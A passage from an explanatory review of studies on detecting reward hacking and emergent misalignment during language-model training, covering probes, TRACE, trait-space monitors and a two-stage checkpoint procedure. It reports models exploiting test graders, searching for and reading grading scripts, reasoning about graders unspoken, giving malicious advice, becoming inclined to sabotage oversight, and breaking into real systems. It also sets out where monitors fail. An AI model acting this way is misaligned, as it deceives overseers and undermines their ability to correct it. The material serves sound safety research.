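All the checkpoints in the first column look healthy if judged only by their hack rate. Within 20 steps, however, those with a high joint score reached a hack rate of 37%, compared with 5% for those with a low score. They even overtook low-scoring checkpoints that were already hacking 15–30% of the time. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it shows that the joint score adds predictive information to a forecast based on current behaviour.

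However, the comparison doesn't hold the training step constant. High scores mostly come later in a run, so a developer who knew roughly when earlier runs went wrong might have predicted some of the difference from the step number. Neighbouring checkpoints also aren't independent, so 200 of them contain much less information than 200 separate runs. And every checkpoint comes from a run that later began hacking, so the comparison can't show how often the score rises in runs that never go wrong.

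Results from other models suggest the score is a rough guide to how much a model will hack. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with a joint score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, and a 7-billion-parameter one with 0.62 and 48%. But an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score, 0.82, and also hacked 48% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training partly suppressed the hacking without reducing the knowledge behind it.

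### Switching the reward off and on

Around step 180, when the main model was hacking about 40% of the time, the researchers made several copies and continued training each with a different reward. In the copy trained on the gold reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the joint score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they switched this copy back to the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so the gold reward had stopped the model from using its exploits without removing its ability to use them.

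This is good evidence that the joint score measures something lasting. But based on the table, a developer would have expected a hack rate of at least 37% soon after the switch, and the rate stayed near 3% until the flawed tests came back. A high score therefore indicates that a model could hack if the reward allowed it. Whether it will hack depends on the grader, so a model in serious trouble and one whose grader had just been repaired could have the same score.

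In three other copies, the researchers repaired two of the three weaknesses and left one. Hacking shifted to the remaining weakness, which accounted for 85–91% of hacks in each copy. Exploit reasoning about that weakness rose 12 to 17 steps before the matching hacks did. One would expect this shorter lead in a model that already knew how to hack. The order was the same in all three copies, but they all started from one checkpoint, so they are not three independent tests.

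### Would a gold test have warned sooner?

The gold score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and eventually fell to 0.12, while the proxy score climbed to 0.86. The decline began about 24 steps before the joint score crossed its threshold, but a developer couldn't have recognised the peak immediately, since scores fluctuate. If the decline was steady and took 100 steps, a test on about 450 held-out problems would have shown the gold score clearly below its peak by about step 118, slightly before the joint score crossed its threshold. A decline that started slowly would have taken longer to detect.

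The joint score relied on gold tests, which Beigi and colleagues used both to find the fixed hacks they asked about and to measure when hacking began. Anyone who could calculate the joint score in this experiment could therefore also have plotted gold performance. Comparing the two would be unfair for a developer without gold tests, and for many real tasks nobody can write a complete set. The questions would be more valuable to a developer who was training on tasks without gold tests and had kept a collection of hacks from earlier runs, though the study doesn't test that case.

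The activation results depend even more on hindsight. The researchers built their directions at step 200, after hacking was well established, and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so nobody could have used them at step 96 of the same run. Directions from a previous run might work, but probes can stop working as a model's weights change, and these would have to keep working across runs as well. The activations also gave a signal only four to seven steps before the direct questions did, which is too little to matter unless checkpoints are very close together.

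There is better evidence that the activations are connected to hacking. Removing all three directions from the model's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on coding questions that mentioned no grader (61% to 59%). But it also increased ordinary failures, so the researchers don't recommend it as a remedy.

The study's exploits were known in advance, and a developer who knew of them would normally just repair the tests. But the directions partly carried over to exploits the researchers left out when building the directions, separating high from low replies about the omitted kind of exploit with an AUROC of 0.81–0.86. This suggests the model represents these exploits similarly, although all three attack the same testing software.

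### The reasoning improved

In PRIME, the model's reasoning improved in one respect as hacking became far more frequent. The model got much better at recognising bad solutions and much more candid about them. The researchers classified how its reasoning described a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, it described 82% of them as correct solutions and 11% as wrong. Those figures were 53% and 34% at step 80, and 14% and 74% at step 200.

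A developer looking for declining accuracy or honesty in the reasoning would have found these figures reassuring. The useful warning came from a growing skill, so PRIME resembles the progress measures used to study grokking, except that this skill made cheating easier. A growing skill is harder to interpret than a decline would be, because understanding a grader also helps an honest programmer, who might take extra care with large inputs if the tests cover only small ones.

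The scoring of self-assessment adds to the difficulty, because the judges gave high marks for a clear and well-justified verdict whether or not it was right. The self-assessment score crossed its threshold at step 27, but at step 40 the model was still defending most of the hacks. The score probably rose early because the model was learning to give confident verdicts, and accurate ones came later.

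### Estimating exploit rates while they are still low

A developer could try to measure how likely rare exploits are instead of asking about them. If a model exploits its grader once in 100,000 attempts, measuring that rate by ordinary sampling takes a very large number of attempts. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried importance sampling, which makes the rare event common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for that change.

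The researchers gave the model the opening words of a chain of thought that was heading towards an exploit and let it continue. Suppose the source of these openings produces a particular opening 1 time in 10, while the model itself would write it 1 time in 100,000. Each exploit that follows this opening then counts as 0.00001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001 of an exploit. If 10 of 100 attempts start with this opening and five of those become exploits, those five add 5 × 0.0001 ÷ 100 = 0.000005 to the estimated exploit rate.

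The method needs openings that lead to exploits but that the model might plausibly write. EleutherAI obtained them by fine-tuning a copy of the model on exploitative programs without any reasoning, then having the copy write reasoning of its own. They tested the method on checkpoints of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it learned from examples of exploits. The estimates were far too low at first and too high later:

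| Checkpoint (training step) | Estimated exploit rate | Rate found by ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

A rate cannot exceed 100%, so the estimate of 140% shows how noisy the corrections are. The earlier errors are more serious, because a developer who trusted those estimates would have thought exploits were up to 100,000 times rarer than they were.

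The trend was more useful than the level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to rank 16 combinations of model and exploit type by how likely the exploit rate was to eventually pass 10%. The ranking was perfect by about step 14. But eight of the ten combinations that never passed 10% came from models trained on ordinary or otherwise unrelated data, so the method mostly had to recognise which models were learning from exploits. They acknowledge that this is much easier than predicting what will happen within a single reinforcement-learning run. Ordinary sampling had also found a tenfold rise in exploits by step 6, and they don't report whether counting those exploits would have predicted the outcome equally well.

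They also looked for words such as "cheat" and "bypass" in the reasoning that came before exploits. At step 15, 62.5% of exploits followed reasoning with no such words, but by step 44 only 16.7% did. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce a program that fooled the tests. This explains why openings about cheating missed them. It also fits the PRIME example from step 40, where the model called its hack a correct solution. If this pattern is general, reasoning about the grader appears after the first hacks but before hacking becomes frequent and deliberate. However, EleutherAI's model learned by copying examples, so the pattern still needs testing in more runs where exploits earn a reward.

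### Detecting hacks that the model doesn't mention

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) reason that a hack usually takes less work than the real task, so a hacking model should be able to earn the reward early in its chain of thought, even if it then writes a full, plausible derivation. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each, and records the average proxy reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against cut point.

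For example, suppose an honest model earns average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.33. A model that has found the answer hidden in the question might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.95. TRACE tests whether the model could already earn the reward at each cut, whereas the causal-importance measure uses similar cuts to test whether the model has reached its own final answer.

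Wang and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems whose answers appeared in the prompt, disguised as problem numbers. As a model began to hack, its TRACE score rose sharply, while the score of a model trained without the loophole stayed low. In one test, TRACE identified hacked answers with an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning. On programming problems, the F1 scores were about 0.6 for TRACE and under 0.1 for the monitor.

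TRACE detects reward hacking, but there is no evidence in these results that it gives advance notice. The researchers report that the score rises once hacking starts, and in the mathematics comparison they began measuring only after the hacking model's reward had overtaken the honest model's. TRACE measures the erosion that the erosion hypothesis describes, in which the answer stops depending on the written work, and here that dependence weakened as hacking began. TRACE could still help developers, because someone reading the chain of thought would often miss these hacks.

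The alarm threshold for TRACE is the average score of the model before training, which is assumed not to hack yet. But an honest model that gets better at a task may also reach answers earlier, and could cross that threshold. The honest models in these experiments didn't, but the problems were hard for them. TRACE also only works on models that write out some reasoning, because it cuts that reasoning short. One small model learned to hack its programming tests without writing any reasoning, so the researchers had to leave it out.

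Activations can reveal hacking during a response too. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a monitor on two versions of each of three models, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. Its classifications agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. Even when hacking examples made up only 5% of the mixture, the scores were 0.76 to 0.91.

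Wilhelm and colleagues write that signals emerge early, meaning early in a response. They did not follow a model through training. The signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. The monitor learned to distinguish models trained on two different datasets, so it may partly respond to differences of style between them. Its readings generally rose with the share of hacking examples, which makes it worth trying across checkpoints, but a rising reading could reflect hacking that had already begun.

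### Reward-seeking across checkpoints of o3

The studies above used small or medium-sized models, and most of the loopholes were planted. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints from a real training run, OpenAI's o3. They compared an early and a late checkpoint on honesty, and tested four checkpoints on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. For example, if the first copy used double quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the 50-point gap would show that the model favors the grader's preference over the users'.

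Style is a good test because neither choice is better, so a change must come from what the model believes about the two parties. Giving the parties opposing preferences also matters because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models often assumed that the others would want the same thing.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour widened from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general. The gap in the grader's favour clearly widened on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. On a second test of honesty, which tempted models to falsify official reports,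 the late checkpoint was again much more sensitive than the early one to what it believed the grader rewarded.

The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to slightly favor the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model. Even if the method is biased towards the grader, a constant bias wouldn't explain a gap that grows over training.

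The o3 results don't show how much warning reasoning about the grader would give, because Højmark and colleagues didn't identify a step at which reward hacking began, and four checkpoints would be too few to date it well. Some behaviour aimed at the grader was also present early on. Both early and late checkpoints sometimes searched for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of attempts on the tests most likely to provoke this. The measure also takes a lot of extra training, since the style tests alone required 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint.

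Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic's models. Probes on Claude Fable 5 distinguished training environments that were easier to hack from those that were harder, and both this distinction and unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. Pushing the model's activations away from the grader representation lowered its training reward, so the representation was affecting its behaviour. These findings suggest that awareness of the grader can build up without appearing in the text, but they don't establish that it came before hacking.

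The o3 result may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for one negative result to explain why their results differ, but it is a reason not to assume that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

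### Can theory predict which traits will spread?

Several researchers have begun to treat habits such as reasoning about the grader as traits that spread through selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. For a trait that is either present or absent in each attempt, a simple version is:

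change in frequency ∝ f × (1 − f) × (reward with the trait − reward without it)

Here f is the trait's current frequency. Suppose attempts that include reasoning about the grader earn 0.3 more reward on average. At a frequency of 0.1%, the right-hand side is about 0.0003, and at 50% it is 0.075, or 250 times larger. A rare trait should therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly, even if its advantage never changes. Hacking in the PRIME experiment followed a similar path.

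A developer could forecast whether reasoning about the grader will spread by comparing the rewards of training attempts with and without it while it is still rare. If 1% of 10,000 attempts mention the grader, the developer can compare those 100 with the rest. Clearly higher rewards for the 100 would suggest that the habit is about to spread. The forecast covers only the near future, because the difference in rewards can change as the model learns. It also requires someone to recognise the habit, which is difficult if the model stops writing about the grader.

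A trait can spread during training without causing any of the reward, an effect called "hitchhiking". *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulated a trait that had no role in the reward. The trait became more common when it occurred more often in good actions, and rarer when it occurred more often in bad ones. A rise in reasoning about the grader could therefore accompany better problem-solving and be harmless. To find out whether the reasoning affects behaviour, a developer would have to change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or remove the relevant activations.

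This account fits part of the reward-switching experiment. Under the gold reward, hacks earn less than honest solutions, so hacking should fall, while knowledge of the exploits may neither help nor hurt and can persist. But the account doesn't explain the result when Beigi and colleagues gave another copy of the model random rewards. Random rewards favor no trait on average, yet the joint score dropped from 0.74 to about 0.15 in 70 steps. Perhaps random updates gradually damaged a fragile skill, but selection alone wouldn't predict that.

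Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a broader framework meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, predicts that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. A trick for one kind of test helps only on tasks with that test, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. With 100 equally common kinds of task, the trick would earn extra reward on 1% of attempts, while a general habit of seeking reward could earn it on nearly all. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out extremely rare. A developer could use this prediction to decide which runs to test most often, but not to estimate the training step at which reward-seeking will emerge.

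## Do activations reveal emergent misalignment before behaviour does?

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves on unrelated subjects, whereas a model that hacks its grader misbehaves on its training task. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on bad advice can have the same effect. OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on wrong car-maintenance advice, and when asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

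Emergent misalignment is a form of misgeneralization. "Give bad advice about cars" and "be a malicious adviser" both fit the training examples, and they lead to different answers only on questions that aren't about cars. It is also one of the easier cases in which to look for an internal warning, because researchers know which examples caused the change and can compare the model before and after training on them.

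### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which were active at once. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad examples, then strengthened or weakened them to see which changed the model's behaviour.

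The feature with the strongest effect responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned copies suppressed them. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Imitating a malicious one makes the model more likely to produce the bad fine-tuning examples, so fine-tuning on them strengthens that character, including its other habits.

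The researchers then fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. With 5% bad examples, the misalignment score was still 0% in both cases, but the persona feature was already clearly more active.

This signal is early in terms of the proportion of bad data, not training time. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each mixture and examined it afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether the feature rose before behaviour changed during the run with 25% bad advice. Both could have changed at the same step. The model trained on 5% bad advice might never have become misaligned, even with longer training.

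The feature can still reveal a problem that a particular test misses. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the misalignment test, yet its persona feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. However, Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and they acknowledge that searching for an unknown problem would be harder.

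*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports a similar gap in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. A score based on how fine-tuning changed the activations detected harmful data when it made up 1% of the training data, while a test of the model's answers found nothing below 7.5%. The answer test used 30 prompts and required a harm rate above 5%, so a single harmful answer would not have counted as a detection.

Parekh also followed a run with 5% harmful data, and the score crossed its alarm threshold at the first checkpoint. But a model trained on 5% harmful data shows no misbehaviour on the paper's own test of answers, so there was no later misbehaviour for the alarm to precede. The score may have detected only the harmful content of the training data. The paper also reports a 70% harm rate for a model trained with the same 5% share, in an experiment on repairing it, which is hard to reconcile with finding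 no misbehaviour in answers at that level.

### A gap that came from the test

Activations can seem to reveal misalignment before behaviour does because the behavioural test doesn't cover the conditions in which the model misbehaves. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. This model can reason before it answers, or answer directly with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan asked it whether it would take opportunities to gain resources or access beyond what its task needed, and counted refusals as aligned.

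The table compares those answers with a reading of power-seeking from the activations, given as a percentage of the shift in the model trained only on harmful answers. The other columns show the drop in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points. All changes are relative to a model trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of data | Power-seeking reading | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
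|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 71% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 94% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning off, Kaplan's activation readings gave no clear advance warning of the change in the model's answers. At a harmful share of 75%, the reading had moved most of the way, but the answers had also moved 71% of the way. At 25% and 50%, the reading was slightly ahead of the answers, but two runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% on this reading, so the lead could be noise. With reasoning on, the answers had barely changed at 75%, so comparing them with the reasoning-off reading would exaggerate the warning.

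Kaplan's experiment also varies the data rather than the training step. To measure a lead time, researchers have to follow a single run across its checkpoints.

### Turning drift into a predicted misalignment rate

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* does this for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They took seven concept vectors from each original model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They measured the drift along each vector every 10 steps, which gave seven numbers per checkpoint.

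Most of this drift was towards a combination of less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Movement in that direction isn't a reliable warning by itself. Two Llama runs had moved almost equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The two runs did differ in their seven separate trait scores.

The researchers therefore trained a regressor, a statistical model that predicts a number, to estimate the misalignment rate from all seven. Their main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each language model, they trained it on 12 runs covering four datasets: insecure code, a mixture containing some harmful requests with compliant answers, bad medical advice, and harmless school mathematics. They measured the true rate at every checkpoint by asking the model 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o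 grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the gradable answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm when its predicted rate passed 6%.

They then tested the monitor on 36 new runs with three other datasets. Of the 468 checkpoints in these runs, 217 were dangerous, and the monitor missed four of them (1.8%). It falsely flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

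This is an excellent detector, but it gave little early warning. Of its 24 alarms, 16 came at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was 0, with individual alarms ranging from 10 steps late to 20 steps early.

### How accurate detection can give almost no warning

The scoring penalizes useful early alarms. Each run had 13 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 120. If a model becomes dangerous at step 40 and stays that way, an alarm that goes off at step 40 and stays on classifies all 13 checkpoints correctly but gives no notice. An alarm that goes off at step 30 gives 10 steps' notice but counts as a false positive. One that goes off at step 50 counts as one miss.

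The monitor's nine errors came from eight mistimed alarms. Three alarms came 10 steps early and one came 20 steps early, causing the five false positives. The other four came 10 steps late, causing the four misses. The mean lead is (3 × 10 + 20 − 4 × 10) ÷ 24, or 0.4 steps.

The researchers also trained the regressor in a way that favours simultaneous alarms. It learned to predict the misalignment rate at each checkpoint from the drift at that same checkpoint, so the better it learned this, the closer its alarms should come to the event. A regressor meant for forecasting would learn to predict the rate two or three checkpoints later. It would also have to beat a forecast based on the current misalignment rate. The researchers report no such test, so the short lead times don't prove that the activations contain no earlier sign.

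The 10-step spacing between checkpoints could also hide a short lead, since the drift in these runs built up over roughly 60 steps. But a steady lead of five steps is unlikely. It would have appeared as a lead of 10 steps in about half the runs and as zero in the rest, and no alarm would have looked late, whereas late alarms were as common as early ones. Individual runs may still have had a five-step lead.

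The point at which each model became dangerous is somewhat uncertain, because 72 answers are a small sample. If all 72 are gradable, crossing the 6% threshold takes five misaligned answers. A model with a true rate of 4% would reach five by chance about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would fall short about 31% of the time. Either error could shift the recorded onset by a checkpoint.

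The timing of the alarm seems to depend on the combination of model and data. It came 10 steps early in all three Llama runs on risky financial advice and 10 steps late in all three Gemma runs on misleading professional advice, so chance probably doesn't explain all the differences. A developer starting a new run wouldn't know whether the alarm would come early or late.

Larger models may leave more time for a warning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it did, so the researchers recommend stopping early. An internal change might be detectable after a model learns the task and before it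 becomes broadly misaligned, but they measured only behaviour.

### Does the monitor detect harm or just change?

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a monitor could score well merely by detecting that training had gone further. To check for this, the trait-space researchers gave the same task to regressors that used other signals. For each signal, the table shows the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints:

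| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main direction of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The choice of traits mattered too. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as formality, humour and warmth missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

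A matched experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers took a set of prompts about extreme sports with answers that endorsed reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They fine-tuned each model separately on the two sets, so only the answers differed. The reckless answers produced final misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with less than 0.5% for the safe ones. The safe answers still caused a lot of drift. In Llama, they caused 72% as much as the reckless answers, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21% as high. The monitor was therefore responding to the pattern across the traits as well as the amount of drift. Across all models, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, but on Qwen it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

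A reading for one trait is much less specific. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and the further shift from harmful advice was only about half as large. A developer who saw only that reading rise would have had good reason to worry, yet the correct advice did not make the model's behaviour less aligned.

### The monitor needs examples of the failure

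The low error rates apply to models and training methods close to those used for calibration. A monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Calibrating it on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. On Phi-4, a model of similar size, the monitor missed no dangerous checkpoints even without recalibration.

When the researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, the drift reached its full size within 10 steps, and the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. If a model was already misaligned when fine-tuning began, the original monitor never raised an alarm. Recalibration did not solve this, because settings that caught most dangerous checkpoints also flagged many safe ones.

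Calibration also requires earlier runs that went wrong. In another test, the researchers left out all the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data. That left no dangerous checkpoints for calibrating the Qwen and Gemma monitors, and three for Llama's. All three monitors missed every dangerous checkpoint in the harmful-advice runs. Mistral's monitor missed only 1.9%, probably because its calibration data still included 65 dangerous checkpoints. The examples needn't closely match the new danger, but a developer must already have made that model misbehave in some way.

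### A study that found no consistent signal

Some 2025 research suggested that emergent misalignment comes with a sharp internal transition. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes two of these findings. Edward Turner and colleagues found that a very small LoRA update learned its misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly training pushes on the weights, peaked well before behaviour changed. Either result could be the basis for an early warning.

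In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. At checkpoints five steps apart, they recorded the gradient norm and whether the LoRA weights had changed direction.

They measured changes of direction by taking the cosine similarity between the step from the current weights back to the previous checkpoint and the step forward to the next one. Cosine similarity is −1 when two steps point in opposite directions, 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. If the weights move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0), the backward step is (−1, 0) and the forward step is (1, 0), so the similarity is −1. If the weights turn at (1, 0) and move to (1, 1) instead, the forward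 step is (0, 1) and the similarity rises to 0.

This measure spiked around step 200 in the first phase of risky advice, but the spike did not match the change in misalignment, and no similar spike appeared in the later phases. The gradient norm also had no clear peak marking the onset of misalignment. The weights changed direction repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues report no reproducible transition that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin.

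The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the trait-space results. Rao and colleagues tracked weights and gradients, not activations. In the trait-space study, the overall size of the weight update was also one of the weakest signals. Rao and colleagues also looked for a visible turning point without training a regressor on examples, whereas the trait-space monitor learned from hundreds of labelled checkpoints. If a quantity and misalignment both rise smoothly, the quantity can track misalignment closely without turning sharply at the onset.

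Their setup would also have been difficult for the trait-space monitor. They used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on which the monitor failed without recalibration, and their second phase started from an already misaligned model. Most of their analysis used a single model and dataset, so their negative result has a narrower basis than the trait-space study's 36 test runs.

The studies largely agree that activations do not reliably give advance warning of emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues found no signal that reliably came before misalignment, and the trait-space alarms came first in only four of 24 runs. The evidence for using activations to detect existing emergent misalignment, at least after calibration, is much stronger than the evidence for using them to predict it.

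Rao and colleagues also found a confound, answer length, that could mislead any monitor. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, then resisted becoming misaligned again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, further risky advice could make the model misaligned again. A probe calibrated on datasets that differ in length or style might detect those differences instead of the harm.

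### Character traits are only indirect evidence about reasons

The trait directions come from instructions about character, such as telling a model to increase its own influence or to defer to human oversight. The researchers take each reading at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so it describes the model's state as it begins to answer, not the steps it then takes to reach an answer. A model that solves puzzles by a shortcut could have the same honesty and harmlessness readings as one that works them out properly. Unlike the PRIME questions, these readings don't test what the model knows about its grader.

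Trait shifts can still be some evidence about a model's reasons. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) studies models trained on answers that contradict their own beliefs. Across four subjects, the traits that shifted most were dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and they shifted further when the training answers were more wrong, as we would expect if the models had learned to state things they don't believe. The same traits showed up when the original model processed the data, before any fine-tuning. That could warn a developer before a run begins, though falser data won't necessarily cause more misalignment.

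A fixed set of traits may also miss some kinds of misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found different misalignment directions for different subjects, with no single shared "evilness" direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that different harmful datasets led to similar directions. Whether the directions are similar may depend on how a model becomes misaligned, so a monitor that detects misalignment from bad advice could miss misalignment with another cause.

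When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice or insecure code, its chain of thought sometimes described taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy". They don't report whether this began before the model gave misaligned answers.

Kaplan's results show no sign that the reasoning worsened before the answers did. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice had aligned reasoning 94.8% of the time and aligned answers 95.1% of the time. For the model trained only on harmful advice, the figures were 89.6% and 84.5%. In 22 of that model's 335 replies, aligned reasoning came before a misaligned answer, and in five, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer. Kaplan had validated the automatic grader only on answers, so its scores for reasoning are rough. But they suggest that the answers had deteriorated more than the reasoning,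 which is the reverse of what the early-warning hypothesis predicts.

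## What could a developer do with such a signal during training?

A signal that gives no advance notice can still be useful during training. If it appears at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint before releasing anything. Earlier warning then mostly saves computing time, because the developer has less training to discard. The checks also have to be practical to repeat throughout training, and the developer has to know how to respond when the signal appears.

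### A two-stage procedure

One workable approach is to let cheap measures decide when to run an expensive one:

1. Before training, fix the test inputs, such as pairs of original and edited questions, questions with planted hints, and neutral prompts for activation readings. Set the alarm thresholds using earlier runs that stayed healthy.
2. Save checkpoints at a fixed spacing.
3. Run the cheap measures on every checkpoint.
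4. When a measure crosses its threshold, run a full behavioural evaluation on that checkpoint, with many sampled answers, unfamiliar tasks and people reading the transcripts.
5. Run the same evaluation on a few scheduled checkpoints even without an alarm, because the cheap measures will miss some problems.

As an illustration with invented compute figures, suppose a run takes 200 hours on 1,000 processors, close to the scale of Olmo 3's post-training, and saves a checkpoint every two hours. The lightweight measures take 2 processor-hours per checkpoint. A full evaluation takes 200 processor-hours and gives results after ten hours. The alarm wrongly flags 5% of healthy checkpoints.

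| Item | Number | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap measures | 100 | 200 |
| Scheduled full evaluations | 5 | 1,000 |
| Full evaluations after false alarms | About 5 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 2,200 |

This adds 1.1% to the cost of the run, compared with 10% for fully evaluating every checkpoint. Staff time may be a tighter limit. If each full evaluation takes a researcher two days, ten take 20 researcher-days. The run lasts just over eight days, so the developer needs at least three researchers to keep up.

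Continuing to train while waiting for evaluation results usually wastes less computing time than pausing. Each pause uses up 10,000 processor-hours, so five false alarms would waste a quarter of the run's computing budget. If training continues, the developer loses those hours only when the alarm is real. Pausing is better if the model could do damage while it trains, for example because it can reach outside computers. If the low-compute measures miss a problem, it could go unnoticed for a quarter of the run, with 40 hours until the next scheduled evaluation and ten more until the results.

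Anthropic used a similar two-stage search on stored transcripts after some of its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In September 2026, it described scanning about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Its Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it never selected the relevant transcripts for review. A quick first check of training checkpoints has the same weakness, because a checkpoint it fails to flag won't get a closer review.

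### What developers already do

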